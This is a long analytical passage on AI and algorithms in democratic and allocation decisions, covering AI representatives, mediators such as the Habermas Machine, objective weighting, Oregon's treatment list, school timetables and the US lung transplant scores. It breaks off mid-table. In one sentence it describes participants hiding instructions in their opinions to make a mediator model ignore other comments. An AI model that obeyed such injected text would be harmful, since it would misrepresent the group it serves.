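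The researchers began with simulated people, whose life stories a language model had written. In 1,000 discussions about rules for swarms of AI agents, the representatives agreed as soon as the system allowed them to stop, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the results. Because a policy statement can be vague enough for everyone to accept, the researchers switched to budgets, in which the group had to divide 100% of the money among four priorities. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for using personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

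They measured a person's influence by how similar the group's final budget was to the one she had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences across the four priorities)

If she wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group settled on 25% for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

The researchers randomly varied six factors across 5,947 simulated discussions. AI representatives had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. They also gained influence by stating the percentages their person wanted, and gained more by stating them honestly than by exaggerating. Speaking later in each round also helped. Representatives running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least, with GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in between. The style of argument, from personal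 stories to structured logic, was the only factor that made no significant difference. A second experiment with five Gemini models confirmed the effects of instructions and speaking order but found smaller differences between models.

Most of these advantages have nothing to do with how much a person has at stake or whether she is right. An east-sider who asked her representative to be brief and polite would lose influence to a west-sider who asked for long, stubborn messages. If everyone asked for long, stubborn messages, the advantage would disappear and the discussions would get longer. The researchers suggest that limiting how often each representative may speak could help, but they haven't tested this. Such limits also wouldn't help a resident whose representative runs on a less persuasive model.

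### What 746 people thought of their representatives

The researchers then ran a preregistered study, meaning they had published their hypotheses in advance. They recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and kept the 746 who passed an attention check. Each participant went through three processes in random order, each dealing with a budget for a different aspect of AI safety.

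- In the *direct discussion*, the person argued for herself with four AI agents, each of which played an invented character.
- In the process with *representatives*, an AI representative interviewed the person and then spoke for her in a discussion with other AI agents.
- In the *single-AI* process, one AI system interviewed the person, added four mock interviews with invented characters, and wrote the budget without any discussion.

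When participants compared the processes at the end, they rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representatives and 6.1 for the single AI. Most preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches the questionnaire that participants filled in after each process. Calculating the share of the gap closed from the published effect sizes for the study's other two satisfaction measures gives lower percentages.

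| Measure | Representatives' lead over single AI | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The leads, measured in standard deviations, are all fairly small. On fairness, the difference between representatives and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

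These figures are weak evidence about replacing public debate, because nobody in the study talked to another human participant. Someone who found the "direct" discussion tiring may have been reacting to four machines that wrote quickly, and one participant complained that it was hard to keep up with them. The researchers also asked whether people would prefer a representative or a discussion with other humans, and responses were evenly split. But participants had just used a representative and could only imagine the human discussion.

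People preferred to speak for themselves even though they generally agreed that their representatives had expressed their opinions accurately. Controlling for those judgments explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between direct discussion and being represented. Some participants missed having any say after the interview, and one wrote that the representative had been "steamrolled". Participants whose representatives were less cooperative liked being represented more, relative to direct discussion. So the uncooperative behaviour that gave simulated people extra influence also pleased real participants. Eighty percent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that somebody would manipulate such a system.

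Participants' preferred budgets also shifted, by an average of 15.4 percentage points during direct discussion and 13.9 points when a representative spoke for them. Some of this is probably the ordinary wavering that the kidney surveys found, though how much is unclear because no group answered twice without going through either process. But the difference between the two processes was statistically significant, which suggests that people reconsider more when they argue for themselves. Anthis and colleagues recommend using representatives to amplify human input, not to replace it.

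### Mediators

An AI mediator leaves people to give their own opinions and make the final decision. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that public decisions get their legitimacy from the free exchange of reasons. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes how it works.

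1. The members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that can pick a winner even when majorities go in circles.
4. The members criticise the winning draft in writing, and the system produces revised drafts.

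According to Google DeepMind's page on the research, 5,734 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, but sharing opinions alone did not have this effect. Tessler and colleagues write in their summary that the machine's statements included dissenting views prominently instead of simply appealing to the majority.

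If the invented city used it, the nurse and the cleaner would each write to a machine and read its summary, but they would never question each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the Communications of the ACM site, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. People can also write to the machine in bad faith. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies participants who hide instructions to the model in their opinions, such as instructions to amplify one view or suppress another. Someone might tell the system to ignore all the other comments and report that the group wants buses.

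A single statement of common ground can also hide a lasting disagreement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to produce several statements instead. The researchers asked 100 people how chatbots should adapt to individual users, and reduced the answers to five statements that represent the range of opinion. They used a language model to estimate how much a given person would agree with a given statement, and to write the new statement that would best suit a given group.

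The procedure is designed to achieve a version of *justified representation*. In its basic form, this condition applies to any group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the participants, where *k* is the number of statements on the final list. If all the group's members agree with some possible statement, at least one of them must agree with a statement on the list. For example, with 100 participants and five statements, if 20 people think the city must keep its promises, at least one of them must agree with a statement on the list. A sample that included the east side in proportion to its population would have only ten people from there, so the condition would not guarantee them this representation unless the list had at least ten statements.

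According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), generative social choice was the only method at the time with provable guarantees of representation. The original proof assumes that the language model answers the questions perfectly. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), extends the guarantees to models whose answers are only approximately right, and limits the total length of the listed statements instead of their number.

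Both mediators also rely on prediction. The Habermas Machine predicts how people would rank drafts, and generative social choice predicts how much they would agree with statements they haven't seen. Unlike with a voting twin, people then read the result and can reject it. Somebody also still has to choose between the clinic and the buses, because a list of five statements doesn't make that decision.

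### Views that people have not formed yet

The tests of twins compare their answers with opinions that people already hold, so they can't show how a person would judge after hearing a new reason. Suppose a west-sider wants the buses and doesn't know that the city has twice promised the east side a clinic. Her bus journeys, past votes and 500 survey answers may be equally consistent with her keeping her view or changing it when she finds out. A twin could therefore reproduce her present preference perfectly and still be wrong about how she would respond to the news.

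Twins can also miss changes that have already happened. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) reports that Trump's approval fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while the twins put it at 46% both times. Their estimates were close for Democrats, whose views had barely moved since early 2025, but up to 19 points too high for Republicans, whose approval had fallen over that period. This is only one question, and the system that Morris and colleagues tested did much better on it.

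A defender of twins can reply that a good enough model could also predict a person's considered view. People often correctly guess how a friend will react to news. A designer could give the twin the council's records and the nurse's testimony and ask how this particular west-sider would respond. This could work in principle, but it would have to be tested.

A suitable test could build on a Deliberative Poll. Researchers would interview a random sample of citizens, build a twin of each and publish the twins' predictions. They would then send a random half of the sample to a weekend of moderated discussion and leave the rest at home. The topic should be one on which participants are likely to hear arguments new to them.

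The score would have to focus on people who changed their minds. If one participant in five switches sides, a twin that always predicts no change is right 80% of the time but misses every switch. The researchers would also need to compare the switches with those among the people at home, some of whom would give different answers by chance. Data like those Anthis and colleagues collected would allow a smaller version of this test, since they recorded each person's interview and her preferred budget before and after each process. A model that could predict which way each budget moved would give the defender some evidence, although the arguments in that study came from machines.

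The hardest arguments to include are those nobody has made yet. No briefing paper contained the cleaner's description of walking home at three in the morning, and a twin can't consider it until she has given it. The small groups at the weekend would also hear different things. If similar participants left different groups with different views, the twin would have a range of considered views to predict, depending on who had been in the room, rather than a single one.

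## Choosing what the system optimises

Almost everyone in the invented city would agree that it should be healthier and safer. A computer can't act on that aim until somebody turns it into an objective by choosing indicators, putting them on a common scale, weighting them and adding constraints.

### From an aim to a number

Suppose the city's planners choose two indicators, years of life added over a decade and assaults prevented. The clinic would add 300 years of life and prevent no assaults. The buses would prevent 40 assaults and add 60 years of life, because fewer people would drive home drunk.

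Years and assaults have different units, so the planners have to put them on a common scale. A simple way is to divide each figure by the best one available. The clinic then gets 1 for life and 0 for safety, and the buses get 60 ÷ 300 = 0.2 for life and 1 for safety. The objective is usually a *weighted sum* of such figures:

score = *w*₁ × life + *w*₂ × safety

| | Life | Safety | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
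|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Buses | 0.2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Switching from the first set of weights to the second changes the winner from the clinic to the buses. A council that had agreed health matters at least as much as safety could have chosen either set of weights.

The scale can also change which option wins. If the planners divide years of life by 600, because a new hospital could add that many, the clinic's figure for life drops to 0.5 and the buses' to 0.1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the buses now win, 0.46 to 0.30. Residents who want to check the city's priorities therefore need to see the scales as well as the weights.

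*Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) describes a school principal who asks an AI model to schedule ten schools. The principal wants few students to start at the same time, which saves on buses, and wants start times to change little, with twice the weight on the first objective. Taken literally, with students counted individually and changes measured in minutes, these weights would justify moving the average start time by almost two minutes to take one student out of the busiest slot. The principal presumably meant something else, but "twice the weight" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the units.

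The principal also adds the constraint that one school must not start at 7:50. Constraints can conflict. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a proposal for drawing school zones in San Francisco, notes that imposing everyone's ideal constraints often leaves no feasible plan. Somebody then has to decide which constraints to relax.

People often can't state their whole objective in advance. Drossman and colleagues tested this with nearly 3,500 conversations between scheduling software and simulated stakeholders, each with a hidden formula for how much it valued every schedule. The software found the stakeholder's best schedule 17% of the time when the stakeholder tried to explain everything in one message, and 65% of the time in a longer conversation where the stakeholder could react to proposals. Real people may be harder to satisfy, since they don't have a fixed formula.

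### The trade-off frontier

Suppose the planners consider two more ways to spend the money.

| Plan | Years of life added | Assaults prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 300 | 0 |
| Smaller clinic and weekend buses | 165 | 18 |
| Buses every night | 60 | 40 |
| Street lighting | 50 | 15 |

The combined plan beats street lighting on both indicators, so the planners can drop the lighting without deciding how much an assault matters. None of the remaining three plans beats another on both. They form the *trade-off frontier*, the set of options where gaining on one aim means losing on another.

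Computers are good at finding the frontier. Even the ten schools in Drossman and colleagues' example have 59,049 possible schedules, far too many for a principal to compare by hand. But choosing a point on the frontier requires a value judgement, and a faster computer is no better at making one. Choosing between the clinic and the combined plan, for example, means judging whether preventing 18 assaults is worth giving up 135 years of life, or 7.5 years per assault.

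A weighted sum can also rule out part of the frontier. Moving to the combined plan gives up 7.5 years of life per assault prevented, while moving from there to nightly buses gives up only 4.8. With a fixed rate of exchange, anyone who accepts the first move must also accept the second, so the combined plan never scores highest, whatever the weights. Many residents might still prefer it because it does something for both aims. A constraint requiring at least 100 years of life and 10 prevented assaults would select it.

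Even the decision to drop street lighting depends on which indicators the city measured. If it had also measured how afraid people are to walk home, street lighting might have scored best on that measure and stayed on the frontier.

### When the indicator becomes the target

Once people start working towards an indicator, it can become a poor measure of the aim it stands for. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control.

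In the early 2000s, the British government told English ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes services whose recorded times bunched just under eight minutes, in some cases because staff had altered the records. The target also gave a crew that was already late no reason to hurry, since nine minutes counted the same as thirty.

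Software that searches for the highest score can make the problem worse even if nobody cheats. Among thousands of plans, the highest-scoring are likely to include some whose benefit the indicator overstates.

### Oregon's list of treatments

Oregon tried to rank medical treatments by formula in 1990. The state could not afford to meet every claim on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* (2007), explain that the state wanted to respond to shortages by dropping the least important treatments instead of dropping patients. An independent commission of 11 people, five of them physicians, would rank the treatments. The legislature would decide how far down the list to pay, but could not change the order.

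The commission asked hundreds of specialists how well thousands of treatments worked. It held 12 public hearings and about 50 focus groups, and it surveyed 1,001 Oregonians on how badly problems such as shortness of breath or hearing loss affect a person's health. It then divided each treatment's cost by its expected benefit and ranked the treatments by the result.

The commissioners, both physicians and lay members, found the order unacceptable. It ranked tooth caps above surgery for appendicitis. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the formula favoured cheap, effective treatments for minor problems, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, over more expensive and less effective treatments for very serious ones.

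Suppose straightening a child's teeth costs $100 and is worth a tenth of a healthy year, while an operation for a fatal disease costs $20,000 and is worth five. The dental work costs $1,000 per healthy year and the operation $4,000, so a formula that ranks treatments by cost per healthy year puts the dental work first. A defender of the formula can point out that $20,000 would treat 200 children, who would gain 20 healthy years between them. The commissioners answered that the formula measures the cost of fixing a condition but not how important it is to treat it. The dispute was over whether many small benefits can outweigh one large one, and better cost estimates would not resolve it.

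Poor data may also have contributed. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the state's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The 1990 list had a rank correlation of −0.08 with those estimates, which is almost no relation. The 1991 list, which the commissioners had rearranged, reached 0.39. The list that people rejected therefore matched the estimates less closely than its replacement did, although critics often cite Oregon as proof that people reject cost-effectiveness.

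To make the new list, the commissioners sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories mainly by what the public had told them. Treatments that fully cure an acute fatal condition came first, maternity care second, infertility services 15th, and treatments with little benefit last. The commissioners used effectiveness and cost only to rank treatments within each category. Finally, they moved individual treatments up or down "by hand".

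The federal government rejected the plan in August 1992. Its lawyers thought the survey might have introduced prejudice against disabled people, violating the Americans with Disabilities Act. The commission disagreed but removed the survey answers, and it could no longer use most measures of health outcomes either. DiPrete and Coffman say this left more to the commissioners' judgement. The dispute continued in 2024, when a consumer advocate sent Oregon's legislators the 1992 letter again, with testimony titled *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

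In 2006 the commission went back to using a formula for the whole list:

score = category weight × total impact × effectiveness × need for treatment

Total impact is the sum of ratings for factors such as healthy years lost, suffering and effects on other people. The category weights run from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for "inconsequential care". Comfort care is weighted at 65, and treatment aimed at curing or modifying a fatal condition at 40. If both are equally effective and always needed, comfort care with an impact of 10 scores 650 (65 × 10) and outranks a treatment for a fatal condition with an impact of 15, which scores 600 (40 × 15). Like the weights used to rank American candidates for lung transplants, these numbers reflect a judgement about which benefits matter most.

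Cost had been half of the original formula, but the new one used it only to break ties. A new formula changes what patients receive only when it moves a treatment across the funding line, and DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme for the state, expected the new list to leave almost the same treatments unfunded if the budget stayed the same.

### Two school timetables

In 2017, researchers at MIT designed software that planned Boston's school bus routes. UVA Darden, the business school where one of the researchers now teaches, reports that the software took 50 buses off the road. According to Route Fifty (2019), the software planned the whole network at once, and the district's route managers then adjusted the result.

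The researchers next worked on start times. One bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times, so letting teenagers start later usually means some younger children start earlier. The computed timetable would have changed start times at about 85% of schools. According to Education Week (2019), it would have saved $20 million a year on transport. More than half the students in every racial group would have started between 8 and 9. At the time, this was true only of white students.

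According to UVA Darden, the Boston School Committee approved the timetable unanimously, although other accounts describe a vote on the policy behind it. Parents, community groups and city councillors protested, and the district shelved the plan two weeks after the vote.

The same team designed the bus routes and the school timetable for the same city, but only the routes were kept. This is plausibly because most people want fewer buses if the remaining ones still arrive on time, but disagree about whose child should get up at six. The timetable did well on average, but that did not help a parent who would have to leave for work before school opened or collect a child in the early afternoon. Sébastien Martin, one of the designers, told Education Week, "The algorithm is not able to make a political decision." He said it could only show trade-offs.

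Two of the designers, Martin and Arthur Delarue, got another chance in San Francisco. A 2019 California law barred middle schools from starting before 8:00 a.m. and high schools before 8:30. The city's schools had as many as 18 different start times, and in December 2020 the district asked Delarue for help.

This time the researchers used a rougher estimate of transport costs, which let them compute a timetable in tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes it had taken in Boston. They narrowed the options to a few thousand timetables that the bus budget could cover, and put them in a Google spreadsheet where officials could tick constraints and see which timetables met them. Delarue told UVA Darden that they were looking for "good enough" timetables, not necessarily the best.

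By April 2021 the district had chosen a timetable with start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Many elementary schools near each other would finish at the same time so their teachers could train together. Delarue, Lian and Martin's *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* reports that all 133 schools changed their schedules in 2021 and that the district saves more than $5 million a year. Three schools kept an interim time for another year, according to the district's page on the changes (SFUSD 2022).

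The study also reports a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives the number as nearly 28,000 and says a majority approved of the changes. But the district sent the survey only to elementary and K–8 schools, which take children up to about 14, and not to the high schools, whose students the law was meant to help.

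*Surprise?*, a student poster that analyses the survey (Patel, 2023), covers 6,304 responses, 531 of them without a satisfaction rating. Response rates at different schools ranged from under 10% to almost 50%. The larger figures may therefore count everyone who received the survey, unless the poster used only some of the answers. Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Start time the parent's school received | Average satisfaction |
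|---|---|
| First choice | 4.09 |
| Second choice | 2.73 |
| Third choice | 1.84 |

Parents who didn't get their first choice were dissatisfied on average, even though officials had explored thousands of timetables. Satisfaction also fell by about 0.03 points for each minute later a school started, or roughly 1.5 points for a move from one slot to the next. The survey mostly shows who liked the outcome and offers little evidence about whether people thought the process was fair.

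### How far the two cities can be compared

Drossman and colleagues, who include Martin, say that Boston's plan failed because the people affected felt excluded, and that San Francisco's succeeded because they could explore the options themselves. That may be right, but San Francisco also had two advantages that Boston lacked. The law required it to change its times, and its schools were teaching online when officials chose the timetable, so families had no current morning routine to defend. Delarue himself called this "a clean slate".

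Accounts also differ on who used the spreadsheet. Drossman and colleagues list principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators, while UVA Darden and INFORMS describe a tool for policymakers and district leaders. If mainly officials used it, the comparison is better evidence about giving officials control than about involving the public. Almost all of these accounts come from the designers or their institutions, and with only two cities nobody can separate the effect of the tool from the effects of the law and the pandemic.

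San Francisco is still a useful example of how to divide the work. The software removed timetables that were bad on every measure, and people chose among the rest. The software only advised, in the sense used earlier, and the officials could discover what they cared about by looking at actual timetables. Similarly, the simulated stakeholders did better in a conversation than in a single message.

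### Votes as the objective

A designer who doesn't want to choose weights could make popularity the objective. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried this at the AI company DeepMind with an online game played for real money (*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

In each round of a four-player game, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same number, between 2 and 10. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule gives everyone an equal share, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin she puts in, so she has a reason to keep her coins and take a share of what the others contribute.

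Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, and three players with 4 coins each put in all of them. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. The researchers took three rules from political philosophy, which would divide the fund as follows.

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to the coins put in | 8.0 | 6.4 |
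| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 3.9 | 7.8 |

To find a more popular rule, the researchers trained neural networks to play and vote like people in earlier games. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a reward, to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to use in a final set of rounds. The researchers updated the simulated players with the new data and repeated the process.

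| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66% |
| Libertarian | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 55% |
| AI rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57% |
| Human referees, trained for about an hour and paid by the vote | 63% |

The tests against the three philosophical rules involved 2,508 people. The AI's rule had a small lead over the liberal egalitarian rule, but the lead disappeared in the most unequal games, where the other players received only 2 or 4 coins each. There it won 47% of votes, which is not reliably different from 50%. Both rules rewarded people for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but the AI's rule gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of them.

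Players had little reason to vote dishonestly. Each rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equalled its share of the four votes, so voting for the rule they liked less could only make it more likely to be used. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result doesn't apply here because the procedure used chance.

Koster and colleagues say that their method relieves AI researchers of having to choose an objective for each problem. It spared them from deciding how much equality is worth, but they still decided who could vote, what the players knew and that the system should maximize votes. Players voted, without discussing it, for the rule they wanted to play under again for money. The researchers asked separately which rule was fairer, but they trained the system to win votes.

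The researchers warn that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense, as other democratic methods can. They consider the problem less serious in this game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one. They suggest adding protection for minorities to the objective, but somebody would again have to choose a weight or a constraint. They also deny that their results support "AI government", and want elected people to keep control of implementing policies.

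The rule trained on self-interested players shows how a minority might fare. When coins were unequal, that rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. It still lost because the rich player soon stopped contributing and everyone ended up with less. She had only one vote in four, so her protection came from being able to withhold her coins. The east-siders in the invented city are outvoted nine to one and have no comparable way to make the rest of the city poorer by refusing to take part.

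## How the United States scores lung transplant candidates

When someone in the United States dies and leaves usable lungs, software calculates a weighted sum for each candidate who could receive them and ranks the candidates by score. The top-ranked candidate's hospital gets the first offer, without a hearing on which patient deserves the lungs.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for allocating donor lungs. Its members include transplant hospitals and the regional organisations that recover organs from donors. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees it. OPTN used to sort lung candidates into classes, so a patient just outside a circle drawn around the donor's hospital could rank behind one just inside it. On 9 March 2023, it replaced the classes with a single *composite allocation score*.

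### Six attributes

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the points that were available under the 2023 rules.

| Attribute | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | Short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Post-transplant survival | Long expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Youth | Joining the waiting list before the age of 18 | 20 |
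| Candidate biology | A blood type, antibodies or height that few donors match | 15 |
| Placement efficiency | A short distance between the donor's hospital and the candidate's | 10 |
| Past donation | Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |

Each attribute also needs a formula that turns a measurement into points. For candidates aged 12 or over, if *d* is the number of days that a candidate can expect to live during the next year without a transplant, then

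urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1) ÷ 24

A candidate expected to live the whole year without a transplant gets 0 points, one expected to live half of it gets about 4, and one expected to live 73 days gets nearly 13. The curve reflects a judgement that a lost day matters more when a candidate has fewer left. Points for post-transplant survival rise in proportion to the expected time, so a candidate expected to live four of the five years gets 20 of the 25 points. A hospital can ask a review board for an exception if it thinks a patient's score is wrong.

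Suppose two adults, Omar and Paula, both have blood type O and can expect to live four of the five years after a transplant. Omar is sicker. Without a transplant, he can expect to live 146 days of the next year, compared with 219 for Paula. But the donor is in Paula's hospital, 1,000 nautical miles (about 1,150 miles) from Omar's. The first two columns below use the 2023 rules. The last two raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights proportionally to keep the maximum score at 100.

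| Points | Omar, 10% | Paula, 10% | Omar, 15% | Paula, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 6.1 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Post-transplant survival | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 |
| Blood type | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency | 7.2 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 15.0 |
| Total | 38.3 | 37.7 | 40.2 | 41.2 |

Omar ranks first with the weight at 10% and Paula with it at 15%, although nothing about either patient has changed.

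### Where the weights came from

OPTN began by working out how much weight its old rules had implicitly given each factor. A research firm, RTI International, used years of rankings under those rules to estimate the weights of a points system that would produce similar rankings. Proximity to the donor received 81% of the weight and medical urgency 7%. For lungs from adult donors, the small weight on age favoured adults over children.

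Alcorn (2020) explains in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* that the 81% figure for proximity comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which may be too far to transport lungs. Over more realistic distances, proximity still counted for more than any other factor, but for far less than 81%.

OPTN then asked people what the weights should be. It used the *Analytic Hierarchy Process*, which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. Participants see two criteria at a time, say which matters more and rate how much more on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Software finds the weights whose ratios best fit the answers. Suppose someone rates urgency 3 against survival, survival 2 against efficiency, and urgency 6 against efficiency. Weights of 67%, 22% and 11% fit these answers, apart from rounding. If she rates the last comparison 3 instead of 6,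 no weights fit all three answers, and the standard calculation gives about 59%, 25% and 16%.

Unlike respondents to the kidney surveys, participants in this exercise answered direct questions about the criteria. Their answers are easier to interpret, but the method assumes that people know roughly how much weight they give each criterion, and the kidney interviews give some reason to doubt that.

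In the summer and early autumn of 2020, 196 people took part. Of these, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients, most of whom had already received a transplant or were relatives of someone who had. Participants spent an average of eight minutes on sixteen comparisons.

Only the transplant hospital professionals ranked medical urgency first. People who worked for organ procurement organisations put past living donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last. Participants also divided 100% of the weight between just two criteria, urgency and post-transplant survival. The general public gave urgency 36% and the hospital professionals gave it 56%, compared with 67% in the old lung score.

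Hospital professionals would have dominated an average that counted every participant equally, so Alcorn also calculated one giving each of the six groups equal weight. The table compares that average with the other sets of weights, all in per cent.

| Attribute | Old rules, as inferred | Community, 2020 | Lung committee, 2020 | Rules of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 18 | 27 | 25 |
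| Post-transplant survival | 3 | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Youth | 4 | 22 | 26 | 20 |
| Candidate biology | 5 | 18 | 10 | 15 |
| Placement efficiency | 81 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Past donation | not included | 11 | 9 | 5 |

The committee's published figures add up to only 91%, so at least one is probably wrong. Even so, the 2023 rules clearly differ from both the community's answers and the committee's. They gave past donors about half the weight that either group did, and gave post-transplant survival more weight than either group did.

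Alcorn told the committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey" and that it should read the participants' comments alongside the ratings. Some participants disputed the questions. One objected to choosing between urgency and survival, saying that what matters is survival with a transplant minus survival without one. Another thought the question's one-year period was too short to judge a transplant by, and the final score counts five years.

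Before the committee settled the weights, Valapour and colleagues simulated how different weights on urgency, post-transplant survival and placement efficiency would affect deaths among people waiting, survival after transplant and hospitals' workload. Researchers at MIT also modeled the options. According to the New York Cardiothoracic Transplant Consortium, which represents patients and professionals in that state, the committee limited the efficiency weight to 10% because simulations showed that a low weight reduced deaths among the sickest candidates. The committee then proposed a set of weights, OPTN invited public comment, and its board approved the policy.

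### Results and a first correction

The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that, in early results, more candidates have received transplants and fewer have died waiting, with no loss of short-term survival after transplant. Women and short candidates seem to have better access than before. These results come mostly from comparing one period with another, so other changes in transplant medicine may explain part of the improvement.

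Candidates with type O blood did less well. They can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can also go to people with other blood types. OPTN changed the points for blood type on 27 September 2023, less than seven months after the score came into force. The change gave type O candidates the full 5 points, type B about 2.2, type A about 0.3 and type AB none. The gap persisted, and OPTN's lung committee met in October 2025 to plan a further change, according to its minutes (OPTN, 2025).

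The board stopped that plan because organ procurement organisations do not always offer lungs to candidates in the order of their scores, as they are supposed to. In 2024 they placed about 15% of lungs out of sequence, and HRSA reported in October 2025 that the practice had become more common since the new score began. The board reasoned that if organisations ignored the ranking, changing the points for blood type might not help the people it was meant to help. It told the committee to work first on making lungs easier to place.

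Organisations skip candidates partly to save time. The 2023 score lets more distant hospitals compete, so more of them appear near the top of each list. A committee member explained that each hospital has an hour to answer its first offer and half an hour for each further candidate, so working through the top 20 could take at least 11 hours. Lungs don't keep that long outside the body, and an organisation that fears losing them has a reason to call a nearby hospital that it knows will accept them.

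### Twelve specialists and a board

The committee met on 17 November 2025 to consider three new ways of awarding points for distance. The simulations, summarised in minutes from OPTN (2025), suggested that each would shorten the median journey by about 100 nautical miles. The second option, with a 15% weight on placement efficiency, would reduce the median number of hospitals among the first 25 places on the list from 16 to 14. Transplants for type O candidates would hardly change, while the shortest candidates and children might get slightly fewer. Deaths among people waiting would rise slightly, but within the simulation's margin of error. The weight at which deaths began to rise depended on how the points fell with distance. Deaths stayed stable up to a weight of about 18% under the first option, but were already rising at 10% under the third.

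HRSA's representative said that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the 2023 score had changed allocation most, and hardly at all in the West. This pattern is some evidence that the score caused the decline. The representative also said that a government could not tolerate the growing legal liability, and that the effects of a new rule would show within about two months.

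Committee members answered that skipping had already declined over the previous two months without a change to the score, and that nobody had shown whether skipping a candidate raises her risk of dying. A representative of the national transplant registry doubted that two months would be enough to tell. Few candidates die in any short period, so a real increase in deaths would be hard to distinguish from chance. Counting deaths might also miss some of the harm, since people who wait longer can survive to transplant but be in worse condition when they get there. The representative added that the change could backfire if hospitals with short or type O patients had to find other ways to get them lungs.

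All twelve members who voted chose to leave the score unchanged and monitor it. The vice chair then asked which option they would pick if the board insisted on acting. Nine chose the second option with a 15% weight, and three abstained.

Three days later, the board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2. Minutes from OPTN (2025) record that out-of-sequence placements of lungs were approaching their level before the 2023 score. Board members discussed whether the improvement would last once organisations no longer felt watched. They also discussed what the decision meant for similar scores for other organs. According to HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026), the agency had told OPTN to stop developing those scores until it had dealt with the problem.

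Both bodies had the same simulated estimates of travel and deaths, but the simulations didn't establish how to weigh an orderly queue against a small, uncertain risk of more deaths. The specialists thought the risk wasn't worth taking yet, and the board thought it was.

The federal government's role is less clear. In its review of 2025, HRSA celebrates a newly independent, elected board, and that board cast the votes. But according to minutes of its executive committee (OPTN, 2026), the change was approved "in response to a HRSA directive". HRSA had also documented the problem, supplied the data and argued for action at the committee's meeting.

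### What the new rule changed

| Attribute | Old weight (%) | New weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant survival | 25 | 23.61 |
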